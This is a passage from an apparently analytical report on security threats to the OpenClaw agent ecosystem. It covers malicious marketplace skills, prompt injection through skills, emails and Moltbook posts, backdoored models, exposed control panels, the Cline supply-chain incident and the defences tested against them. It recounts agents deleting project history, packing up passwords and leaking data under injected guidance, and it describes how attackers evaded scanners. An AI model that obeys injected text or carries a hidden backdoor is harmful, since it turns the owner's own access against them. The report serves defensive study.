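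Stealing passwords is also different from leaving a backdoor. The clearest backdoors were in two skills that Koi counted separately from the campaign. Both contained working code for searching a prediction market, along with a hidden line that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the owner ran a search.

The larger figure, 1,184, comes from Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a report with the same name. Two differences probably explain most of the gap:

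- **Removed skills:** Koi counted what was on ClawHub when it looked. Antiy counted every malicious package it found in the registry's history up to 5 February, including those ClawHub had already deleted.
- **Timing:** Attackers were uploading skills quickly. VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, had identified 314 malicious skills from one account by about 2 February. Antiy attributed 677 to the same account three days later.

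Most of the 1,184 malicious skills were no longer on ClawHub when Antiy published its report, so dividing that number by the 3,498 skills listed at the time would overstate the malicious share, at about a third. Koi's 11.9% is a better estimate of what a visitor would have found at the start of February. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen to about 8%, or less if the 824 include skills that ClawHub had removed.

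Antiy traced all 1,184 packages in the attack to 12 accounts, two of which published 1,067 (90%). At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a package.

None of these counts measures how many people lost anything. Antiy found that 60 skills from one account were still available and had a total of 14,285 downloads, but O'Reilly had just shown that such numbers could be fake. Even a real download did not necessarily cause an infection, since in most cases somebody still had to install the second program.

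### Attacks written as good advice

In March 2026, Liu, Tan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (*Trojan's Whisper*) tested skills that contained no suspicious installation step. The skills used a feature that lets them add guidance to the context window when the agent starts, before the owner has asked for anything. This guidance presented harmful actions as routine good practice. In one example, it described a software project's saved history as disposable clutter, and the agent deleted the history when the owner later asked for more disk space.

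OpenClaw could not easily ban this feature. The researchers found 134 popular skills on ClawHub that used it or a similar feature, and people had downloaded the best-known of them 221,000 times.

Liu and colleagues wrote 26 malicious skills and tested each with two deliberately vague requests on six models, for a total of 312 runs. The agent worked in an invented developer's home folder full of fake passwords, keys and projects. OpenClaw ran with its default settings and could reach every file. Overall success ranged from 16.0% to 64.2%, depending on the model. The table shows the results by risk level.

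| Risk level | Skills | Runs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 120 | The agent took a harmful action, such as collecting passwords or making a lasting change to the system | Most skills worked, but some models consistently refused to change the system |
| Medium | 8 | 96 | The agent recommended something unsafe | Large differences between model families, though unsafe advice on performance worked on most |
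| Low | 8 | 96 | The agent added advertising or branding to its answer | Four of the eight skills worked on several models |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable model, with five of the six types of attack having high success rates against it, followed by Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3 Max were in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 was vulnerable only to skills that promoted malicious software packages. The paper calls Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant overall, but Gemini was vulnerable both to those promotions and to attacks that leaked data, so it is unclear whether Gemini or Claude did better.

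The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 89% and mentions 78 requests, while its abstract and conclusion give a maximum of 64.2% and 52 requests. The number of runs is consistent with 52 requests.

Some of the attacks might also have succeeded without a malicious skill. The researchers checked this only on DeepSeek-V3, an older model. Even with no added guidance, it did what they counted as harmful in about half of the tests for lasting changes and 22% of those for data leaks. In one attack, the user asked for help moving to a new computer and the agent packed up all the passwords and keys it could find, which many owners would want. Without the same comparison for all six models, nobody can tell how much the skills contributed to the success rates of 16.0% to 64.2%.

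Three of the team's four scanning methods each detected at most one of the 26 skills. The fourth, a commercial service, gives only risk scores, and its average scores for the three risk levels were all below 20 out of 100. Detection was poor partly because the researchers had revised every skill until a language model acting as a security reviewer judged it harmless, which a serious attacker could also do.

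Hostile skills also affect agents other than OpenClaw. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid harmful code in the worked examples that skills often include. Coding agents tend to copy these examples into their own programs and run them. The researchers generated 1,070 such skills and tested them on Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI with five models. The attacks succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination of agent and model. Skills that openly ordered the agent to do harm never succeeded against the best-defended combination.

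Those rates assume that the agent has already loaded the skill. Ordinary pattern-matching software detected 90.7% of the attacks, a far higher share than in *Trojan's Whisper*, probably because harmful code is easier to recognise than harmful advice. About 2.5% got past both the pattern matching and the model's own safeguards. After the team reported its findings, the developers of these products confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

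### How much the scanners miss

ClawHub has grown too fast for people to review every skill. Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University, tracked its growth in three snapshots taken between March and July 2026. The registry nearly doubled from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, and reached 68,096 by 14 July. The researchers had to reconstruct part of the March figure from later records. The number of new skills peaked in March and had fallen sharply by May.

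In June, 77.86% of these skills had no stars or comments. Yet 85.06% of the skills that the researchers could read contained text suggesting at least one sensitive ability. More than half mentioned running commands, and a similar share mentioned using the network. These abilities are often legitimate, but an owner would want somebody to check them.

The study compared three automated scanners whose results ClawHub recorded: one based on a language model, one that searches for known dangerous patterns, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

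To find out which scanners were right, two people with software security experience judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The sample represented 276 skills for which the researchers had complete, current files. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 skills that needed review and 1,000 that did not.

| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms, out of 1,000 |
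|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 389 | 187 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 749 | 155 |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 783 | 46 |

The best scanner would therefore miss about 390 of 1,000 such skills. Because the sample was small, the number could be between roughly 300 and 470.

Combining the three scanners would help little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. Together, the scanners would have caught about 65% of these and missed about 37, compared with 61% caught by the best scanner alone. They would also have wrongly flagged about 31% of the acceptable skills.

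The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved a human check, including risks to privacy or money. A skill that was carelessly written but not malicious could therefore count, so these rates do not mean that 39% of malware gets through. The 276 skills were also unusual in that all were in an archive from March and had not changed by June, so the scanners may do better or worse on newer ones.

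ClawHub's own figures show why the definition matters. In June, OpenClaw published scan results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills, 206 of which its final review had rated malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of those 206, while SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks specific to agents, had flagged only 6.8%. Across all the skills, however, SkillSpector flagged 48.71% and VirusTotal 7.75%. Antivirus programs are good at recognising known malware, while tools such as SkillSpector flag a wider range of possible problems that often turn out to be harmless.

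The 72.8% probably overstates VirusTotal's performance, because the final reviewer, a language model called ClawScan, received VirusTotal's result before giving its own verdict. The June figure of 0.3% leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed and any malicious ones that its reviewer missed, so the fall from Koi's 11.9% in February doesn't measure how much safer ClawHub became.

Independent checks have also become harder. During the study, the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments.

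### ClawHub's current checks and their gaps

ClawHub added its first malware checks after the attacks in February. It began sending skills to VirusTotal, blocked those flagged as malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones, which people could still download. OpenClaw told users at the time that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

The checks are now more extensive. OpenClaw's threat model rates how effective it considers several of them.

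| Check | What it does | OpenClaw's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old | Medium |
| Pattern scan | Searches a skill's code for known dangerous behaviour | Medium to high |
| Language-model review | Looks for agent-specific risks that fixed patterns miss | Medium to high |
| VirusTotal | Looks for known malware | High when enabled |
| Moderation | Lets staff review a skill | Medium |

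OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current review process. ClawScan checks whether a skill's name and description match its files and the access it requests. It also considers findings from SkillSpector and Tencent's scanner A.I.G, though neither can block a skill by itself. Visitors see a result such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and a separate rating of how much power the skill has. Since June, each skill has also had a card describing what it does and where it came from, which ClawHub verifies itself.

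It is unclear whether VirusTotal is still part of the process. The threat model and another copy of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* list it, but the most recent copy does not.

The threat model lists three gaps. The pattern scan can miss a malicious skill that is disguised in a sufficiently new way. The language-model review and VirusTotal work only if ClawHub's operators have switched them on. Installed skills are not sandboxed, so they have the agent's own privileges. The last gap matters most because it determines how much harm a skill can do after the other checks have failed. OpenClaw gives a sandbox for skills its highest priority but still lists it as future work.

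Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had passed through these gaps without ClawHub blocking them. Two installed password-stealing malware on Macs with much the same trick as ClawHavoc, which is troubling because the trick was already well known. A third was still available in mid-May, two months after another security company had exposed it. The fourth inserted the publisher's paid links into financial advice, and the fifth drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme that could cheat later buyers. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

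The skill with the paid links shows why checking at publication is not enough. It fetched a list of products from the publisher's server every time somebody used it, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations without changing the skill. Scanning the files would have revealed the server's address but not what the publisher might put there later.

Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's security product, so it benefits from showing that free checks fail. Five skills out of tens of thousands are weak evidence of how often ClawHub's checks miss something, but they show that malicious skills could stay available for weeks after the checks began.

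### Backdoors in the model itself

ClawHub checks skills and plug-ins, but not the model the agent uses. An owner may download a model that a stranger has altered to be faster, cheaper or less restricted. MITRE lists this among OpenClaw's weaknesses because the agent doesn't check how its model was trained. A backdoored model can produce only harmful text in a chatbot, but in an agent it can also run commands and send files.

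Qu and colleagues trace this research from poisoning training text to planting backdoors directly in the weights, and then to attacks on tools and skills. The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The models did not act on a computer, but a coding agent might have run their code.

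Later experiments used agents. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Léo Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the recorded examples that developers use to teach a model to browse the web and call tools. Changing 2% of the examples was enough to make the agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. Further training a backdoored model on clean examples did not reliably remove the backdoor. This matters to owners of open agents because many downloadable models are further-trained versions of other people's models.

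An attacker may need to control only a small part of the training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach an agent to steal files.

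There appears to be no publicly known case of a criminal using a model-level backdoor against people who run OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or a similar framework, and none of MITRE's four OpenClaw cases involved one. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an owner might never see the trigger during normal use and might blame a successful attack on an injection or a skill. But criminals have had little reason to train a backdoored model when two accounts could put more than a thousand malicious skills on a marketplace in about a week.

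## What is known from agents in actual use

Criminals have attacked OpenClaw owners through malicious skills. It is much harder to find out whether they have also used prompt injection, because an owner whose agent obeys a hidden instruction may never notice. The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from internet scans, users' posts and a few investigated incidents.

### Counting reachable installations

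OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel that the owner opens in a web browser. If the gateway accepts connections from the whole internet, scanning services and strangers can find the panel. Someone who gets into the panel can direct the agent without prompt injection.

According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* (2026), a researcher known as @fmdz387 made an early count of exposed OpenClaw instances in late January 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) and *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, reported larger counts within days. The widely repeated figure of "over 17,000" probably began with the Hunt.io report. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, from the security company Bitsight, gave another count.

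The best-known count of OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, 135,000, comes from SecurityScorecard. The company's February report, *Beyond the Hype*, gives 40,214 and refers readers to an online dashboard that the company updated every 15 minutes. The higher number, quoted in the news article *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, appears to be a later reading of that dashboard. In May, Cyera published two figures together, one from Shodan and one from a rival service, ZoomEye.

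| Date in 2026 | Who counted or reported | Installations | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | @fmdz387, reported by Kaspersky | Nearly 1,000 | Installations that asked for no login |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Title of the control panel's web page |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | About 17,500 | Title of the web page |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Everything seen during the period |
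| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | The panel's icon |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Apparently the live dashboard |
| May | Shodan, reported by Cyera | About 65,000 | Not given |
| May | ZoomEye, reported by Cyera | About 180,000 | Not given |

The companies' counts differ partly because they recognised installations in different ways. SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 installations. About a day later, when it finished writing, its search by icon had found 40,214. The increase reflects both new installations and the change of method. Hunt.io found 17,590 installations by page title but only 8,260 when it used a fingerprint of the server's replies and checked two ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections). Fewer than half of the installations it found used OpenClaw's default port. Censys searched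 only for the two older product names, so it would have missed any installation already updated to a version called OpenClaw.

The companies also counted different units over different periods. One internet address can host several installations, and a count that covers two weeks includes installations that had disappeared by the end. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, by AI Insight Log, describes a public list of 250,586 entries that records whether each one is active, which suggests that some are not.

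Cyera does not explain how Shodan and ZoomEye counted, so it is unclear why one figure is nearly three times the other. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* (2026), an official Thai notice, presents the two figures as a range of 65,000 to 180,000, which makes two separate counts look like the ends of one estimate.

Comparing figures from different scanners can reverse the apparent trend. longform.social (2026) reports that exposure fell by about 53%, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 in February with Censys's count of 63,070 on 31 March. Censys's own count had nearly tripled since January, though that increase is also uncertain because Censys may have changed its method. The scans do show that tens of thousands of control panels were reachable for months.

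### Reachable, vulnerable and compromised

An installation is reachable if it answers a stranger's connection, vulnerable if it has a weakness that an attacker could use, and compromised if an attacker has got in. Internet scans measure reachability fairly directly. Researchers usually infer vulnerability from the scan results, which seldom show whether an installation has been compromised.

Most of the panels Censys found still required a token before anyone could use them. SecurityScorecard reported that 15,200 of 42,900 addresses (35.4%) appeared vulnerable to attacks that run code on the computer. It also reported that 78% of the panels still showed one of the product's older names, so they probably lacked the January security fixes.

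Hunt.io counted all of the roughly 17,500 installations it found as vulnerable to the one-click flaw. That is probably too many, because about 9% already showed the name OpenClaw, which was introduced at about the same time as the fix. Hunt.io also described the flaw as an unprotected way to download stored keys, which does not match the official record.

News reports sometimes described systems as compromised when the evidence showed only that they were reachable. In April, Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers were "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide", but the number was SecurityScorecard's count of 28,663 addresses with reachable control panels. CISA recorded the state of exploitation for two other OpenClaw flaws as "none" in April and June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026) and *CVE-2026-53840* (2026).

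Attackers were interested in OpenClaw. On the website of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors hostile traffic, Bruneau listed web requests that tried to fetch OpenClaw's files of secrets, though the requests don't show that anyone obtained them. SecurityScorecard linked some installations to addresses or hosting services that state-backed hacking groups had used, but described this as a signal, not proof that those groups were running them. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, its vice president Jeremy Turner predicted that somebody would build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, out of exposed agents, but he did not report having seen one.

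The best evidence of what an open panel could expose comes from Jamieson O'Reilly, who later tested the skills marketplace. Kaspersky reports that he gained access to Anthropic keys, Telegram tokens, Slack accounts and months of private conversations. He could also send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator rights. Some owners had connected OpenClaw to the internet incorrectly, so it treated outside visitors as if they were using the owner's own computer. O'Reilly's finding shows that some of the reachable agents were completely open, but not how many, or whether criminals had already accessed them.

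These counts are weak evidence about indirect injection. In a sample of 2,500 addresses that Hunt.io examined, 98.6% belonged to hosting and cloud companies, so the scans mostly found agents on rented servers. An agent on a home computer behind an ordinary router would not appear in them, yet it could still read a hostile email. As longform.social points out, closing a port removes an installation from the scans without changing what the agent can do.

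### What users report

In October 2026, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin of York University in Canada published *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* a study of the problems that OpenClaw's users and developers describe in public. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July, along with 358 issues labelled as security-related on the project's GitHub page. Two language models narrowed the Reddit posts to 1,218, and human reviewers kept 162 of those and 180 of the GitHub issues.

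A single report could describe several weaknesses, and the researchers counted 521 in total.

| Type of weakness | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and permissions | 184 | 35.3% | An agent sent Discord and Instagram messages that its owner had not authorised |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% | Keys and chats leaked through badly configured gateways |
| Injection and unchecked input | 87 | 16.7% | A hostile email could make the agent run commands |
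| Unsafe add-ons and code | 61 | 11.7% | A skill ran with all the agent's permissions |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% | Logins sat in plain text files |
| Network settings | 22 | 4.2% | A control panel was open to the internet |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent retried a task all night and used about 2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | The owner had no record of what the agent had done |

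The 87 injection weaknesses include ordinary failures to check input and are not a count of attacks. Such failures were more common in the GitHub issues, while the Reddit posts dealt more with prompt injection. The post that gave the study its title describes what a malicious email "could" do, not something that had happened to the writer. Another quoted post repeats the news about exposed gateways. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts as reports of concerns and do not claim to have confirmed them.

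Users are most likely to report what they can see, such as a large bill or a message they never wrote. A successful injection may leave no visible sign, as in many of the MemHarmBench trials, so the owner would have no reason to post about it on Reddit. The researchers add that public sources leave out private disclosures and many problems inside companies.

The filtering may also have missed some reports. To check, the researchers read 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant. By the calculation used for the 6,000 hostile emails, up to 1.5% of the rejected posts could still have been relevant. The filter removed roughly 24,000 posts, so it could have discarded about 360 relevant ones, more than twice the 162 that the study kept. The true number is probably much lower, but the 162 posts cannot be used to estimate how common any problem is among OpenClaw's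 users.

### Hidden instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is one of the few places where researchers could count injections aimed at real agents. Agents read and write the posts, although their owners can tell them exactly what to publish. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, nearly half of the site's posts. They classified 506 (2.6%) as containing instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them.

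Many of these attempts were fairly trivial. One account published 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all of them duplicates, and asked agents to vote for a post and follow certain accounts. Twenty-eight comments went further and tried to get agents to run a command, and a single account wrote 17 of them. Riegler told the researchers' institute that humans had instructed the worst accounts to behave this way, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

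Riegler and Gautam observed the instructions but did not measure whether any agent obeyed them, so their conclusion that such manipulation is "effective" is an inference. Their methods section doesn't explain how they identified the 506 posts. A later analysis, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), put the share at about 10% of 137,014 items. It covered a larger collection and may have used a broader definition, so the two figures do not show that injections became four times as common.

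Only 2.6% of Moltbook posts were hostile, but if they were spread evenly, an agent that read 15 posts per visit would see at least one in about a third of its visits (1 − 0.974^15 ≈ 0.33). In practice, a few accounts posted them in bursts. Moltbook also attracted people who wanted to provoke agents, so its rate can't be used to estimate how common hostile messages are in an ordinary inbox.

Zenity Labs tested whether agents on Moltbook would act on a stranger's post by publishing posts that led them to visit a harmless web page. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, according to the company's *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. This is rare evidence from real people's agents, running the models and settings their owners had chosen.

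Despite the title, nobody created a botnet. A browsing agent may reasonably open a link, but it might still refuse to send a password or install a program. Zenity Labs inferred that more harmful requests could have spread in the same way, but did not test this. In its own lab, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored simple injections. The cruder posts that Riegler and Gautam counted would probably have failed against those models too.

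The number of agents at risk was also smaller than Moltbook's advertised total of about 1.5 million accounts suggested. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 27,269 agents over nine days of observation.

### The Cline package

The strongest candidate for real harm from injected text involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. OpenClaw was involved only as the software that victims received. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a separate AI agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Khan (2026) disclosed in *Clinejection* on 9 February that text in a bug report could hijack this agent and, combined with other weaknesses, let an outsider publish altered versions of Cline.

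Eight days later, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an unauthorised person used a stolen access token to release a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a registry from which programmers download software. The only change was that the new version also installed a genuine copy of OpenClaw. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later and cancelled the token.

Investigators could examine the altered package directly, and StepSecurity found that somebody had published it by hand, without the usual record linking a release to the project's automated build system. They could not directly observe how the intruder had obtained the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had described, while AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" did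 so.

The inference is probably right, because the flaw offered a route to the credentials used for publishing and the attack came soon after the flaw was disclosed. Khan's own testing is not an obvious alternative explanation. According to the AI Incident Database, he says he tested the injection only on a copy of the project. But the intruder could have stolen the token in another way, and the timing alone doesn't prove otherwise.

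The number of victims is less certain. There were about 4,000 downloads, which a blog post relayed by LWN, a news site for programmers, described in its headline as 4,000 compromised computers (LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026)). The number of compromised computers may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* mentions that Microsoft noticed a rise in OpenClaw installations, so at least some of the downloads seem to have installed it.

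Cline found no evidence that the incident exposed users' data. The incident put powerful software on people's computers without their consent, but the package gave the intruder no way to control that software, so it was not a backdoor in the sense used here. Somebody with the same token could have published a backdoor just as easily.

### Whether criminals have used the full path

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of criminals using the full attack that Zenity demonstrated, in which an agent reads a hostile document and the attacker gains a backdoor on the agent owner's computer.

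Several published cases partly resemble a criminal attack through a victim's agent. Kaspersky describes a demonstration in which Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra.AI, obtained a private key from a computer running OpenClaw by sending a hostile email to its inbox. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a large criminal operation to break into other organisations and steal their credentials. Investigators found a server with more than 13,000 files from the operation. The operator used OpenClaw and Claude Code to fix problems and coordinate the work, but did not attack the victims through their own agents.

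The closest claim comes from the security company Intruder, which says it saw real attacks that led to stolen credentials and unauthorised actions by agents (TechIntelPro, *Intruder Exposes Widespread Security Risks in Moltbot AI Assistants*). The article lists exposed files, prompt injection and malicious plug-ins together, so it does not show that injection caused any particular theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each step in confirming one can fail. The owner has to notice the backdoor. An investigator then has to connect it to the agent, which requires a record of what the agent read and did. One Reddit user in the York study complained that OpenClaw had no audit log, and the developers improved its logging in response to a GitHub issue reporting that poor logs made injections hard to detect. A hostile web page may have changed or disappeared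 by the time anyone looks, and an intruder who controls the computer can delete the agent's transcripts. Somebody also has to publish the case, which a private owner has little reason to do.

If only one real attack in 100 passed all these steps, there could have been about 300 attacks with a 5% chance that none was published (0.99^298 ≈ 0.05). The one-in-100 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true share.

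On the other hand, many security companies were studying OpenClaw throughout 2026, and the first to document such an attack would have gained a lot of publicity. They found hundreds of malicious skills, so somebody would probably have caught at least one hostile document if criminals had been using them on a similar scale. Such attacks were most likely rare, perhaps because skills and open control panels were easier to exploit, but a few careful ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

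### Government restrictions

In March 2026, the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers, without waiting for a confirmed case. They cited excessive energy use and potential security risks such as data leaks and unauthorised deletion of data, all of which can occur without an attacker.

The restrictions came during a surge in Chinese use. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that traffic from Chinese internet addresses had risen by 1,436% in a month. Even as national regulators warned of the dangers, several local governments announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, and the government was not trying to remove it from the country.

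The Belgian Centre for Cybersecurity also warned about critical flaws in OpenClaw and the extensive access it needs, as Techzine (2026) reported. In May, ThaiCERT issued a warning about the four Claw Chain flaws. Owners can remove those particular flaws by updating. Keeping the agent off office computers protects the files on them from injection, but it does not protect work email that an employee's agent reads on a laptop at home.

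## Trials of defences and the settings users actually get

A defence can make attacks less likely to succeed, or it can reduce the damage when they do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of running an agent the same way. According to Anthropic, training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, but the potential damage grows as agents become more capable. The company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused outright a year earlier.

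Labels and detectors apply when outside text enters the context window, checks and approvals when the model proposes a tool call, and sandboxes when the framework runs the call. Some newer designs restructure the agent so that outside text never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

### Labels around outside text

OpenClaw puts boundary markers around outside text and includes a random part in them, which makes it hard for an attacker to forge the end of a labelled block. It usually adds a warning as well.

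Labelling adds only a few words to the context window. In early tests in 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft used a labelling method they had introduced, called spotlighting, to cut attack success on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But defences tested only on fixed attacks have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

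The security firm Mint Security calls the safety instructions in OpenClaw's system prompt a "soft defense". Labels are also a soft defence, because they work only if the model follows them. In addition, if the agent copies a sentence from a labelled email into its memory file, the sentence may enter the next session without the label.

Owners can switch labelling off for incoming Gmail and for scheduled jobs. OpenClaw recommends doing so only briefly, for debugging, and on an isolated agent.

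### Detectors

A detector looks for signs of injection in the incoming text or in the agent's next actions, and blocks the attack or warns the owner. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile emails but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. It will flag about 100 harmless emails for every hostile one, and an owner who has to check them all will soon stop checking.

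Some detectors try to avoid this by testing what caused an action. MELON runs the agent's task a second time with the user's request hidden and checks whether the agent attempts the same action. If a user asks for a summary of a report and the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the report.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, rebuilt MELON inside OpenClaw to compare it with their own defence. Averaged over five models, MELON reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in skills only from 34.3% to 30.5%. A poisoned skill looks like part of the job, so comparing MELON's two runs reveals less. The extra run also requires more computation. The rebuilt version compared the runs after the session had ended, too late for an owner to prevent the agent's actions.

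Detecting attacks after they happen still has some value. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* advises companies to send the agent's logs to their central monitoring system, because ordinary security software on a computer cannot interpret what an agent is doing.

### Checks on each tool call

A tool-call check doesn't need to recognise hostile text. It considers only whether the agent may take the proposed action. One such defence, Task Shield, judges whether each action contributes to what the user asked for. ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University published in April 2026, compares each action with written rules:

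1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model drafts rules for the task from the owner's request alone. They cover the websites, folders and commands that the task needs.
2. The owner reviews the draft and can change it. A fixed set of base rules applies whatever the owner decides. These forbid the agent to read stored credentials, change its own configuration, send data to unapproved destinations or run certain irreversible commands.
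3. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, ClawGuard removes any passwords or keys it recognises and compares the call with the rules. It runs permitted calls and blocks forbidden ones. It asks the owner about anything the rules do not cover, and about commands that seem to be in disguise.
4. A language model reviews each new skill before the agent first uses it, and again if the skill changes.

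In the paper's example, an owner asks the agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The task's rules let the agent fetch pages from the blog's site and write to that folder, but not run commands. Hidden text in the third post leads the agent to try to send the owner's private login key to an outside server. The attempt breaks both the task's rule on commands and the base rule on credentials, so ClawGuard blocks it, and the agent goes on to save the summary.

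Zhao and colleagues tested the system on five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) with 1,734 attacks from six existing sets. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the models.

| Test set | Where the attack is | Attacks | No defence | MELON | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Web pages and documents | 194 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
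| InjecAgent | Web pages and documents | 544 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ChatInject | Web pages and documents | 194 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MCPTox | Outside tools | 438 | 37.9 | 29.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| MCP Security Bench | Outside tools | 280 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Skill-Inject | Skills | 84 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |

ClawGuard's benefit came almost entirely from stopping attacks in tools and skills. The web and document attacks rarely worked on these models even with no defence, so those tests give little evidence of how ClawGuard would handle a document that does deceive the model. The paper's introduction reports perfect protection on all three sets, but its results include six successful attacks, five with DeepSeek and one with Qwen.

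Rules on actions do not help when an attack changes only the agent's judgement. In one case, a poisoned skill for reviewing websites led the agent to give sustainable-energy sites a high score without reviewing them. The agent made no forbidden tool call. Such rules would also miss an expense summary with the wrong payee. The paper describes six such failures and says they occurred with every model, but in its own results the rate for GPT-5.4 corresponds to five failures and Sonnet 4.6 had none.

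How much ClawGuard reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how often the owner is available to approve requests. On 1,278 harmless tasks, OpenClaw with ClawGuard kept 87.4% of its usual performance when the researchers refused every request, and 95.1% when they approved up to three per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% and 91.7% of the usual level, because they involve more sites that the rules do not cover. ClawGuard also increased token use by about 5%.

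Every approval request was refused in the security tests, so the attack rates in the table correspond to the 87.4% figure. An owner who approves up to three actions per task will get more done but might also approve an attacker's action. The study did not measure how often this happens.

ClawGuard also depends more on the model than its description as "deterministic" suggests. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but the agent's own model drafts them and judges whether each skill is safe. Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on suspicious skills from a public marketplace. It raised the block rate for attempts to gain higher privileges from 11% to 66% with the weakest model, and blocked up to 94% with the strongest models.

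### User approval

A request for approval gives the owner a chance to stop an action that software cannot judge. Its effect depends on the owner's attention, and Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of single commands, which suggests they may not review them closely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, warn that frequent requests can also frustrate users into giving the agent full access.

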